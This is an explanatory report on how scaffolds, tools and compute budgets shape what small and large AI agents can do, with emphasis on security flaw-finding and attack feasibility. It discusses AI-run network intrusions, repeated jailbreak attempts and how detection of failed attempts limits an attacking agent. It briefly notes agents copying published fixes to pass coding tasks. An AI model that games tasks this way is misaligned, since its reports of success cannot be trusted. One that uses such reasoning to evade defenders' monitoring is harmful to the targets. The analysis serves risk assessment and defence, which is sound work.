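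Qiao and colleagues' negative result depends on rounding. Every extra "+1" changes the answer to the sum 1+1+1+…, but they prove that for any one transformer with fixed precision, two long enough sums of this kind with different answers will produce exactly the same output. A transformer tracks word order with position codes calculated from sines and cosines, and rounding makes these codes repeat at regular intervals. In a very long run of identical terms, extra terms either contribute nothing to attention or push its total past the largest number the format can hold, which makes the attention weights zero. Chain of thought does not help, because the two sums also produce the same reasoning.

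This failure may occur only far beyond any practical length. With four decimal places of precision, the proof may need up to about 6 trillion repeated terms per layer to guarantee failure, although a particular network may fail much sooner.

Unlimited precision does not fully solve the problem. Qiao and colleagues show that changing one token in a text of n tokens affects the output of a transformer with L layers by at most a constant times (ln n)^(L−1)/n. This limit shrinks towards zero as n grows, so when the answer depends on a single digit, the network eventually cannot give the right answer with any fixed margin of confidence. At a million tokens, the expression is about 0.00001 for a two-layer network, but about 10^29 for a 32-layer network, which is too large to rule anything out at that length.

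Their agent avoids long inputs to the part of the network that does the work. It keeps the Turing machine's tape in an external memory and repeats a loop:

1. The model reads the memory and decides whether the computation has finished.
2. If it has not, a search tool finds the few symbols around the current position.
3. The model applies one rule to those symbols.
4. A replacement tool writes the result back to memory.

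The tools only find, copy and replace text, and they are the same for every Turing machine. One network can make both the decision in step 1 and the calculation in step 3. The loop runs about once for each step of the original machine.

The two papers' results are compatible because they hold different things fixed. In Li and Wang's proof, the parameters stay the same for longer inputs, but the rule that assigns position codes changes because it must identify the token at the far end of a longer window. Qiao and colleagues require the whole model, including its position codes, to stay fixed for every length. Under Qiao and colleagues' definitions, Li and Wang's construction appears to be a family of closely related models, one for each window length. Li and Wang also use an idealised form of attention that puts all its weight on the highest-scoring position, and they let old tokens drop out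 of the window. Qiao and colleagues' transformer spreads rounded weights over the whole text, which causes the overflow.

In both papers, the model needs something besides fixed weights to keep track of position and hold the data. Li and Wang use a growing window with adjusted position codes, while Qiao and colleagues use external memory and a search tool. In practice, the software and hardware around the model would provide these, so the results support the view that a model's ceiling depends on the system it runs in.

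They do not contradict the counting bound on what weights can store. Li and Wang point out that their theorem also covers the universal Turing machine, which reads the description of any other machine and imitates it. One small transformer could therefore run any program in its prompt. Its weights would hold only the rules for following programs, and all the knowledge and skill would be in the prompt, just as a universal machine running a chess program plays good chess only because somebody wrote the program.

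A small network with enough memory could therefore carry out any attack plan that a program can express, but it needs the plan first. In a case of misuse, a person could supply it. The theorem doesn't establish whether a model acting alone could find or write the plan itself.

Li and Wang suggest that the network could find its own programs through Leonid Levin's universal search, which runs all possible programs side by side, gives shorter ones more time, and checks their answers. The search is slower than the best possible program by a constant factor, but that factor roughly doubles with each extra bit in the program's length and is about 10^30 for a program of only 100 bits. The method also needs a quick way to check each answer, and a plan for deceiving a bank's staff can't be checked the way a proof can.

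The theorems also make absolute capability a less useful measure, because it covers whatever a system could do given any affordances. Those could include a library of every useful program, which would make even a tiny universal network capable of any computation. An assessor learns more by asking which programs and documents an agent could actually reach.

### What a tool saves the model from storing or writing

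Turing completeness concerns what a system can compute with unlimited memory and time. Other theorists have studied how much memory and time a tool saves a model that has limited amounts of both.

*T1* (Kang, Jeong and Cho, 2025) studies small models that check answers to mathematical problems. In its theoretical example, a model must decide whether equations of the form a + b = c are true, where a and b are whole numbers below M. There are about 2M³ such equations, or about 2 billion when M is 1,000. The paper's lemma is that a nearly perfect learner without tools must retain an amount of information about its training examples that grows at least as fast as M³. With a tool that does the addition, that amount falls to zero.

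The lemma applies to a learner that treats each sum as a separate fact, but not to every learner. A network whose weights encoded column addition would check all 2 billion equations correctly without retaining any training examples. Song and Ye's small networks similarly learned a general method for division instead of memorising answers. The figure of zero also assumes that the model always uses the tool correctly, but its weights still have to store how to write a request and read the reply.

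The argument works better for facts that follow no rule, such as the name of a hospital's software supplier. If the model can find and read these facts with a search tool, its weights need to hold only a general method of searching, which takes up the same space however many facts it looks up.

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, focus on how many tokens a solution takes. Suppose a problem requires checking each number from 1 to 10 million. A model that writes out the checks at ten tokens each needs 100 million tokens. A model with a code interpreter can write a loop in a few dozen tokens, and a loop over a billion numbers would be about the same length. Lin and Xu call the strategies that a model can express within a token budget its feasible support. They prove that for any budget, a tool enlarges this set for some sufficiently large problems. A tool never shrinks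 the set, because the model can leave the tool unused.

A companion theorem covers answers that a model cannot work out at all. Lin and Xu imagine a black box that assigns a random string of m bits to each input. A model that can query the box gets the string with certainty, while one that cannot must guess, with a 2^(−m) chance of being right. For 256 bits, that is about 1 in 10^77. Similarly, a model cannot work out a random password by reasoning, but it can get the password if it has permission to read the file that stores it.

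A long chain of thought can in principle carry out any polynomial-time computation, but the tokens required soon exceed what a context window can hold. An interpreter makes the benefits of chain of thought more practical by running most of those steps on an ordinary processor, which makes few errors and uses very little compute per step.

Lin and Xu, however, define a strategy as feasible if the model has any chance above zero of producing it. Language models normally give every token some tiny probability, so even an untrained network would have every short program in its feasible support. The theorem shows that a short solution exists, but not that the model is likely to write it.

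Their experiment with Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, gives some evidence that a trained model does write such solutions. When each version made 256 attempts at each of 512 hard mathematics problems, 15.4% of the problems were solved only by the version with an interpreter, and 1.8% only by the text-only version. But the tool-using version had received extra training on mathematics, while the text-only version was apparently the original Qwen3-8B, so tools may not account for the whole gain.

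### Existence, running time and errors

Li and Wang, like Qiao and colleagues, choose their networks' weights by hand to carry out a known set of rules. Training instead adjusts the weights to predict text or earn rewards, and these proofs don't show that it would arrive at an exact simulation. Zubić and colleagues state that their results concern what a model can express, not what it can learn.

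A network far smaller than any language model could encode a universal Turing machine, since some of these machines have only a few dozen rules. But Turing completeness isn't enough to make a system dangerous, because nearly every programmable device has it. Unlike a pocket calculator, a harmful agent must be able to choose good steps in an unfamiliar situation. The theorems don't establish that ability, because they apply to machines for which someone has already written the rule for every step.

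Li and Wang's construction is also slow. To simulate a Turing machine that takes t steps and uses s cells of tape, the transformer must generate on the order of t × s tokens. For a million steps and 1,000 cells, that is about a billion tokens, which would take nearly four months at 100 tokens per second. An ordinary processor does a million steps in a fraction of a second, so an agent that can run code avoids most of this delay by writing a program for the processor to run. The theoretical result therefore matters most for agents without a code interpreter, but it is too slow to be of much use to them.

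Errors are the largest gap between theory and practice. The simulations assume that the network applies every rule correctly. If a real agent completes each step correctly with probability p, independently of the other steps, and cannot repair a mistake, its chance of completing k steps without error is p^k.

| Reliability per step | Success over 50 steps | Success over 500 steps | Steps at which success falls to half |
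|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | About 1 in 140 billion | 14 |
| 99% | 61% | 0.7% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 61% | 693 |

Small gains in per-step reliability thus let an agent carry out much longer plans. Raising reliability from 95% to 99% makes the feasible plan about five times longer, and raising it from 99% to 99.9% makes it another ten times longer. This supports the capacity view's claim that long plans are a barrier for weak models. But the barrier depends on the error rate, which better training can lower without changing a model's size.

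In their own experiment, Qiao and colleagues gave three models 1,300 arithmetic expressions of 1 to 30 operations. Each model either answered in one response or worked as an agent, doing one operation at a time and writing each result to memory. At 30 operations, the agents were more accurate by 18 to 35 percentage points. On short expressions, they sometimes did no better or did worse, because each extra call could introduce a mistake, and a wrong result in memory spoiled all the later steps. Working as an agent cut GLM4.5-air's mathematical failures from 341 to 126 but raised its failures of format or length from 11 to 90.

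The formula underestimates success if the agent can check its work. Suppose a step succeeds 95% of the time, a test catches 90% of the failures, and the agent gets one retry, which also succeeds 95% of the time. Each step's reliability then rises to 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 99.3%, and success over 50 steps rises from 8% to about 70%. This assumes that the test never rejects correct work and that the agent does not just repeat its mistake. Repeating the whole task also helps, since twenty independent attempts with an 8% chance each give about an 80% chance that at least one succeeds.

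Whether an agent can retry depends on the task. When a program fails its tests, the agent loses a few seconds and can fix it. A failed login may alert a security team, and a person who sees through a deception may warn everyone else. An agent attacking a defended target therefore has fewer chances to retry without consequences than one solving exercises, so its errors may prevent more harm than we would expect from the same error rate on a coding test. Errors have the opposite effect in accidents, where a single wrong step can cause the harm.

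## What small models achieve inside a strong scaffold

Software security offers the best-documented test of whether a good scaffold can make up for a weak model, because a program's maintainers can confirm or reject each reported flaw. The debate began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected partners. Anthropic said the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. If much smaller models can do the same work in the right scaffold, restricting one powerful model prevents less harm than it seems to, and rules that exempt small models miss part of the danger.

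### Cheap models on isolated code

Stanislav Fort is the founder of AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing software flaws. Within two days of the announcement, he reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that cheap models could repeat much of Anthropic's published analysis. For flaws that Anthropic had showcased, he extracted the relevant code, described its context and asked eight models to assess it. Each model had a single call and no tools, so it could not search the rest of the program or run anything.

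All eight models found the showcased flaw in FreeBSD, an open-source operating system. One of them, GPT-OSS-20b, uses only 3.6 billion parameters for each token, but it has about 20 billion in total, and Li's recall tests suggest that the total better predicts what a model knows. Another, DeepSeek R1, has 671 billion in total. The result therefore shows more about cheap models than about tiny ones.

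The models did worse on a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system. Only GPT-OSS-120b, which uses 5.1 billion parameters per token, explained the whole flaw, and one other model explained part of it. Qwen3 32B, which had analysed the FreeBSD flaw correctly, labelled the OpenBSD code secure. On a short program that looks unsafe but is not, some small models gave the right answer where larger ones from Anthropic and OpenAI failed. Fort first ran that test in May 2025, however, and newer Claude models pass it. He concluded that security skill is "jagged", meaning it does not rise smoothly with size or price, and that a company's advantage lies in the system around the model.

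A reader then gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and it still reported a flaw. Fort repeated the check with six models, running each three times on each version. Every model found the flaw in the original code in all three runs. On the repaired code, only GPT-OSS-120b was right in all three, and 12 of the 18 runs were false alarms.

In a program with 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed, a model that catches all ten but also flags two-thirds of the sound ones would produce about 6,670 reports, of which one in 667 is real. The model would probably flag a smaller share of ordinary functions than of repaired ones, which differ from the flawed versions by a single check. But a model that gives the same verdict on the flawed and repaired versions of a function has not shown that it understands the flaw.

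### Small models in a whole-codebase scanner

Critics objected that isolating the code was the hard part. The FreeBSD kernel has about 7.5 million lines, and giving a model the right function removes the need to search them. For the OpenBSD flaw, the prompt also hinted at the kind of error to consider. Fort had acknowledged both points and called the scores an upper limit on what the models would achieve in an autonomous scan. He replied that any well-designed scaffold narrows the search first. Anthropic's own set-up had Claude rank a project's files and then started with the most promising ones.

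Fort, in *System Over Model*, tested that reply with a simple scanner that works through every file of a codebase:

1. A small model writes a briefing on the file, including where outside data enters it.
2. A second call looks for flaws, using the briefing and prompts tuned to common memory errors.
3. Further calls challenge each finding, with the results of text searches across the codebase, and a last call decides whether to keep it.

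The model never chooses where to look next and cannot run code. Three of the models had also taken the isolated-code test, so their results on the same FreeBSD flaw can be compared:

| Model | Found the flaw: isolated function | Found the flaw: whole file in scanner | Cleared the repair: isolated function | Cleared the repair: whole file in scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
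| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

With the scanner, the three models cleared the repaired code in eight of nine runs instead of five, but found the flaw in six instead of all nine. The second task was harder because the file had 1,653 lines. The improvement on repaired code may also be overstated, because a run seems to have counted as correct if the scanner did not report that particular flaw, whatever else it reported.

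Fort then ran the scanner on about 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel, using GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time. Hundreds of findings passed the scanner's own checks. AISLE reviewed the top 30 to 40 with the help of coding assistants and reported several to FreeBSD. A maintainer confirmed one bug, and the security team was still assessing a memory error that appears to be about 26 years old. Small models can therefore help find new flaws in a large program without anyone telling them where to look. But people and other AI tools did the final filtering, and Fort doesn't say how many of the remaining findings were real. He also expects such a simple scanner to miss many of the flaws AISLE's main system has found.

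Semgrep, which makes code-scanning tools, tested several models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, in a general-purpose scaffold, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. It pointed them to the files containing the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws, but none found either flaw. In AISLE's scanner, GPT-5.4 had found the FreeBSD flaw in all three runs. The prompts and procedures differed in many ways, but the contrast suggests that AISLE's prompts and repeated checks contributed a good deal to its success.

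The critics also make the technical objection that finding a flaw is not the same as building a working attack. Fort asked the models to reason about exploitation but did not test their ideas, and he accepts that Mythos Preview may be far ahead at building attacks. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known browser flaws into attacks, Mythos Preview reached the most severe outcome on 16 to 18 of 41 flaws, while GPT-5.5 did so on one or two. Fort answers that defenders only need to find flaws and fix them. That is a fair defence of his product, but an attacker needs a working exploit, so AISLE's studies leave out the step that matters most for harm.

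AISLE also has a commercial interest in the conclusion that the system matters more than the model. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort responds by citing public records. Security advisories credit AISLE with 20 of the 23 flaws disclosed in three OpenSSL releases, and with three in FreeBSD, the same number as Anthropic in that release cycle. Outside maintainers confirmed these flaws, so the counts do not depend on AISLE's word. But they do depend on how long and where each company searched. AISLE's main system has used many models, including some of Anthropic's, so its record is evidence for a good system rather than for small models.

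### Changing only the model or only the scaffold

AISI's simulated corporate network comes closer to a complete attack. An agent must carry out 32 steps in sequence, from first entry to full control. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, in 3 of 10 runs (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026, *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*). A later version finished in 6 of 10 runs, and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10.

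These comparisons suggest that the model matters, because newer models got much further on the same task. The exact ranking is less certain. If two models were equally good and each finished about half its runs, chance would produce a gap of three or more completions in ten runs each about a quarter of the time. Larger token budgets can also take an agent further. A modest gain in reliability would be enough to explain the difference. If every step were equally hard and independent, raising the success rate per step from 96.3% to 98.4% would double the completion rate from 30% to 60%.

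GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a scaffold can change a very capable model's score. The benchmark puts an agent in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. "OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3" (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports a score of 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. ARC Prize treats the lower score as the one to compare with other models, because it uses the same standard harness for every developer.

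A weak model might gain just as much from the second harness, or it might gain nothing because it can't use what the harness keeps in its context. To find out, researchers have to run several models in each of several harnesses.

### How much of the variation each explains

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, ran three models with published weights in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. They counted each attempt as solved or failed and worked out how much of the variance in outcomes went with each factor:

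| Factor | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Task | 31.7% |
| Model | 2.65% |
| Scaffold | 0.29% |
| Particular pairing of model and scaffold | 0.36% |
| Variation between attempts that nothing above explains | 65.0% |

The task explains more of the variance than any other factor because some tasks are easy for every model and others are hard for all of them. The model, the scaffold and their pairing together explain only 3.3%, but the model accounts for four-fifths of that.

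In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three widely used coding harnesses. They also repeated runs with nothing changed, which most such studies don't do. On the 45 hardest tasks of a standard benchmark, the median rerun changed the outcome of 13% of tasks. Switching harness also changed 13%, while switching model changed 26%. No harness was best across the models. Liu and Han also cite *Agents' Last Exam*, a 2026 benchmark on which scores spanned 4.9 points across five harnesses with one model, and 16.8 points across twelve models with one harness.

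Other comparisons find much larger scaffold effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that, on the same benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of tasks in one scaffold and 34% in another. Some of the gap may come from a poor fit between scaffold and benchmark. Liu and Han mention a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to a benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. Developers have removed most of these faults from mature commercial harnesses, which may be why swapping one for another changes so little.

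The ranking of models can also depend on the scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimates how well each of 22 benchmarks would reproduce its rankings under new conditions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for rankings of complete systems, each a model in a particular scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for rankings of the underlying models.

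Adding more tasks does not remove this problem. In Hardy and colleagues' formula, as the number of tasks grows without limit, the reliability of a ranking of models approaches

V(model) / (V(model) + V(pairing)/k),

where V(model) is the variance due to lasting differences between models, V(pairing) is the variance due to models suiting some scaffolds better than others, and k is the number of scaffolds tested. If the two variances are equal, reliability cannot exceed 0.5 with one scaffold, 0.67 with two or 0.8 with four.

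Results on security tasks also depend on the scaffold. *VulnGym* (2026) tested three models in three scaffolds on hard cases that required finding flaws in whole codebases. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the lowest detection rate of the three models in Claude Code (9.7%) but the highest in OpenHands (22.6%). GLM-5.2 tied for first in Claude Code (12.9%) and came last in OpenHands (6.5%). The percentages are consistent with a set of 31 cases, so the widest gap may be only five cases. All the scores were low, so none of the models was reliable in any scaffold.

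A model's skill only partly determines whether it does harm. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied a similar analysis to about 60,000 safety results from six models in four scaffolds. The scaffold's average effect was again small, but the variation in its effect across safety benchmarks was 3.2 times as large. A scaffold that looks harmless on average may therefore make a model less safe on a particular kind of task.

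### Much smaller models

Most of these studies used models with far more than a few billion parameters. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, tested four models of 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters in five harnesses. In the 18 tasks, the agent had to produce files such as a cleaned dataset or a report, and a program scored the files from 0 to 1 without using the agent's claims about its work.

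| Model size | Mingbird | pi | goose | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 billion | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 1.9 billion | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| 3.7 billion | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| 4.7 billion | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.15 |

The harness accounts for 54% of the variance in these 20 average scores, the model for 30%, and particular model-harness pairings and chance for the other 16%. In Dan and colleagues' study, the model accounted for four-fifths of the corresponding variance. But the split here depends heavily on which harnesses the researchers chose. Without mini-swe-agent, whose required reply format these small models could rarely follow, the model's share rises to 45% and the harness's falls to 41%.

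Wang and Huang built Mingbird for models of about this size and had written the tasks in earlier work. Two of the rival harnesses are products designed for strong models. The results show that a harness designed for small models can help them a great deal, but they are not an impartial ranking of the five harnesses. Scores also varied between runs. In two repeats, the smallest model in Mingbird scored 0.50 and 0.43, down from 0.66.

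Of 357 usable runs, 127 produced none of the required files, and 85 of those ended normally, without an error. Mingbird makes six checks before accepting that a task is finished. Switching off all six made no clear difference to the score, although Wang and Huang had expected Mingbird's advantage to come from them. But removing one rule that stops the model from repeating the same action lowered the smallest model's score by 0.41 points.

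### Whether scaffolds close the gap between models

The 4.7-billion-parameter model outscored the 0.75-billion one by 0.72 in pi and by 0.30 in Mingbird. Mingbird narrowed this gap by more than half, mainly by raising the smaller model's score. Dan and colleagues also found that the weakest of their three models was the most sensitive to its scaffold. Its best and worst scores were 7.5 points apart, compared with 0.9 and 1.7 for the other two.

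Some other results show more capable models gaining more from a scaffold. Wang and Huang describe a comparison by Starace of three scaffolds and five models on GAIA, a test of general assistants. On the harder tasks, the most capable model gained the most, contrary to Starace's prediction that better models would depend less on the scaffold. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that giving models worked examples tripled the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, although each combination had only 15 tasks. In a ten-model study that Wang and Huang cite, harness gains shrank with capability on repairing known issues but grew with it on open-ended programming.

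One reason for the disagreement is that scores have limits. A strong model near 100% has little room to improve, so any improvement in the weak model appears to close the gap. A very weak model may stay near zero in every scaffold, so the gap appears to widen when stronger models improve. Wang and Huang found that these limits, together with one model from a different family, could make the harness effect in their data appear to rise, fall or peak with model size. They conclude that the four sizes they tested cannot establish which pattern is correct.

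Another reason is that a scaffold may help with only one part of a task. Suppose, with invented figures, that a weak model finds the right piece of code 10% of the time and a strong model 80%. Once they have the code, the weak model recognises the flaw 50% of the time and the strong one 90%. Overall, the weak model succeeds 5% of the time and the strong one 72%. A scaffold that always supplies the right code raises these figures to 50% and 90%, so the gap falls from 67 points to 40.

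Suppose the task also requires a working exploit, which the weak model can build 1% of the time and the strong one 50%. Without the scaffold, the weak model completes the task 0.05% of the time and the strong one 36%. With it, the rates are 0.5% and 45%, so the gap widens from about 36 points to 44.5. The scaffold makes the weak model ten times as likely to succeed, but it adds far more successful attacks for the strong one. AISLE tested how well models find flaws, and a scaffold can handle much of that task, whereas its critics were mostly concerned with exploits.

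A scaffold can also help by saving context. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) found that, on long programming tasks, a harness that shortens old tool results greatly improved scores when the context window was nearly full but made little difference when there was plenty of room. A small model with a short window may therefore gain more from this feature than a large model with a long one. But a scaffold's overhead is also a bigger problem for small models. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* found that the difference in cost between scaffolds grew as models got smaller, because long instructions and tool descriptions take up a larger share of a small model's context.

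A strong scaffold does not make small and large models interchangeable. On Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters per token, solved at most 15 in any of three harnesses, while Claude Opus 5.5 solved at least 36 in each. Vats and Golev (2026) found in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* that the harness affected token use more than success. Tokens per solved task differed 40-fold across the combinations they tested, while paired success rates differed by at most 8 points.

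### Who supplied the missing skill

Riegler and colleagues tested how much a small model contributed to a system's success. They wrote a program of about 550 lines with nine deliberate flaws and gave it to agents running a model with 1.2 billion parameters. The full system, which also had hand-written patterns for spotting suspicious code, prepared test inputs and a tool for detecting crashes, found all nine flaws. Without the hand-made parts, the agents triggered no crashes that would prove a flaw and correctly identified the faulty line in only two cases.

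The scaffold's designers supplied nearly all the skill. Conventional analysis found seven of the nine flaws, and the one finding credited to the model's own reading of the code duplicated one from another part of the system. The designers had also revised the scaffold repeatedly against these same nine flaws, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how it would perform on another program. They also did not try a larger model, which might have needed less help.

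AISLE's scanner is a less extreme case. Its prompts contain expert knowledge about memory errors, and its code repairs the small model's badly formatted replies, but the model still had to recognise flaws in files that nobody had prepared for it. Mingbird's rule against repeated actions keeps a model working long enough to use abilities it already has, but adds no knowledge of any task. When a small model succeeds because of its scaffold, the designer may therefore have solved the problem in advance or only removed an obstacle.

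Training is another way to supply a missing skill. In *Antares*, Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters to search codebases for flaws. They report that on 500 tasks from real projects, the largest came close to GPT-5.5 and beat open-weight models more than 200 times its size. This shows that training can give a small model at least one useful security skill that would otherwise come from the scaffold or a much larger model. It does not show that a small model can carry out an attack, because the test gave models the general type of flaw and asked them only to identify the vulnerable files.

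Sometimes a model succeeds because its tools let it look up the answer. When Liu and Han first let agents use the web, those running DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of runs. Dan and colleagues saw a frontier model copy reference solutions on 351 tasks it had solved, and it still solved only 237 of them after they blocked GitHub. Success on these tasks came partly from access to other people's work rather than from programming skill. A real attacker with the same access would have the same advantage, so a test without the web measures the model's own skill more accurately but can underestimate what a deployed agent can do.

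For misuse, it may matter little whether the skill comes from the model or the scaffold, provided the attacker can get both. Riegler and colleagues accept that the expertise a good scaffold requires would keep it from ordinary attackers, but not from states or organised criminal groups, who can hire experts. Once somebody publishes a scaffold, others can use it without that expertise. AISLE has published its scanner so that defenders can check their own code, and an attacker could run it on the same code.

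But a published scaffold contains only the methods its designer thought to include. A small model that depends on it is likely to fail when a target behaves in a way the designer did not foresee, whereas a stronger model may work out what to do next. A small model in a good scaffold is therefore more dangerous for repeated work on familiar kinds of flaw than for a long attack on an unfamiliar network. None of these studies has shown a model of a few billion parameters succeeding at such an attack.

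## How far limits on compute, time and money hold an agent back

An agent that succeeds once in a hundred attempts may still do harm if it gets hundreds of attempts. The number it gets depends on how much compute, time and money someone allows it, which is separate from the model's skill and its tools. Limiting these resources usually makes actions slower or less likely but still possible, whereas removing a tool makes some actions impossible.

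Six limits matter here:

- tokens per attempt, which limit how long one line of work can get;
- the number of attempts, or how often the agent can start again;
- parallel copies, or how many attempts can run at once;
- elapsed time, after which the agent must stop;
- spending power, the money it can use for things other than its own computing, such as renting a server;
- the rate of action, or how often it can do something outside its own software, such as log in or send a payment.

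Loosening one limit on an agent can make another less effective. One agent needs twelve and a half days to make 300 attempts of an hour each, while 30 copies working in parallel need only ten hours and use the same number of tokens. But the copies save no time if the target accepts only one login an hour. A cap on tokens also does little to restrain an agent that can buy more computing itself.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

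If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 1% and k = 300, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the chance of at least one success is about 95%.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 300 attempts | 3,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 26% | 95% |
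| 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% | Nearly 100% |
| 10% | 65% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

As a rule of thumb, if each attempt has a probability p of succeeding, an agent needs about 3/p attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. These attempts need not be expensive. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, so the 300 runs needed when p is 1% would cost about $3,000.

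The formula holds only if the failures do not share a cause, someone or something recognises a success, and failed attempts leave the target unchanged. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) states the last condition explicitly for tests of agents. That condition fails when a real target raises an alarm after a failed attempt.

### Failures that share a cause

A 1% average success rate can mean that every attempt on every target has a 1% chance of success, in which case 300 attempts on one target have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. It could also mean that one target in a hundred always gives way and the other 99 never do. Then 300 attempts on a randomly chosen target still have only a 1% chance of success, because the first attempt determines the outcome of the rest. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that putting an average success rate into the formula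 gives an upper bound, and that real results fall below it whenever some problems are harder than others.

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an agent made 250 independent attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software faults. The share it solved at least once rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, above the best single-attempt score at the time, 43%. But if every fault had been equally hard, about 27 attempts at each would have been expected to solve 99% of them.

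Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained the pattern in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* On any single problem, the chance of continued failure shrinks exponentially, as the formula predicts. Across a whole set, the average improves much more slowly because a few problems with tiny success rates remain unsolved for a very long time. They found the same pattern in repeated attempts to jailbreak models. The exception was Llama 3 8B, which was jailbroken on every harmful prompt within the allowed attempts, so no hard cases slowed the average.

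*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) reanalysed the SWE-bench Lite runs and found that the unsolved share falls roughly as k^(−0.12), where k is the number of attempts. Doubling the attempts therefore removes only about 8% of the remaining failures, and halving the failures takes more than 300 times as many attempts.

Current agents show the same pattern. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents 280 chains of 20 programming requests, each request building on the code left by the one before. The agents completed an average of 51% of chains on a single try. If tries were independent, eight at that rate would complete nearly every chain at least once, but the agents completed 71%. All ten agents failed the same 16% of chains on the first try, so changing models may help less than one would hope. Iyengar (2026) reports in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that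 two older models from different companies, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B, mostly got stuck on the same mathematics problems.

A failed attempt can also make the next one more likely to fail, because the agent's earlier mistakes stay in its context. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) cites a coding agent whose success rate rose from 76.1% to only 81.2% over three consecutive attempts in the same context. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached 98.6%. The paper attributes the gap to the failed work left in the context, but the same two success rates could also occur if some tasks were simply too hard for the agent.

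An assessor who has watched an agent make ten attempts at each task cannot simply extrapolate to how many tasks it would solve with 1,000 attempts at each. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) proves that this holds even with an unlimited number of tasks, because many different mixtures of easy and hard tasks fit the same ten-attempt results.

Shared causes of failure protect a particular target much better than they protect targets as a group. If one target in a hundred can always be breached, an attacker who tries 300 randomly chosen targets once each has a 95% chance of breaching at least one.

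### Recognising success and avoiding alarms

An agent that produces a right answer among 300 wrong ones still has to pick it out. Suppose a check accepts right answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f, and the agent acts on the first answer that passes. Iyengar's formula for the chance that this answer is right, however many attempts the agent makes, reduces to

tp / (tp + f(1 − p)).

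If each attempt has a 1% chance of being right, and a check passes every right answer but only 5% of wrong ones, the first answer to pass has a 17% chance of being right. More attempts cannot raise that chance, because a wrong answer usually passes first. Iyengar shows that on one set of mathematics problems, a model produced at least one right answer to 98% of them, but its most common answer was right for only about 43%.

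Agents are often poor judges of their own work. When Cuadron and Gupta asked models whether finished code was correct, the models were right 53% of the time. Giving them the outside message "verification failed", with no further detail, and one chance at repair raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. But extra attempts can also make accidents more likely. By the formula in *Bounded Loops* (2026), if a check wrongly passes 5% of bad work, there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten bad attempts will pass.

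This condition protects against some harms much more than others. An intruder knows at once whether a password worked, while someone following a flawed laboratory procedure may not find out for weeks. A fraudster who sends 300 different emails does not need to know in advance which one is convincing, because a victim's reply will show it.

The same formula covers alarms. Let t be 1 and let f be the chance that a failed attempt gets the agent shut out for good. For an agent that succeeds 1% of the time:

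| Chance that a failure ends the attack | Chance of ever succeeding |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 20% | 5% |

If a defender notices 5% of failed attempts and shuts the agent out on noticing one, the agent will almost certainly have either succeeded or been shut out within 100 attempts, so a budget for 300 adds practically nothing. Noticing even a small share of failures can therefore limit an agent more than a tight cap on compute, provided the attacker can't return with a new account or switch to another target.

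### Larger token budgets in cyber tests

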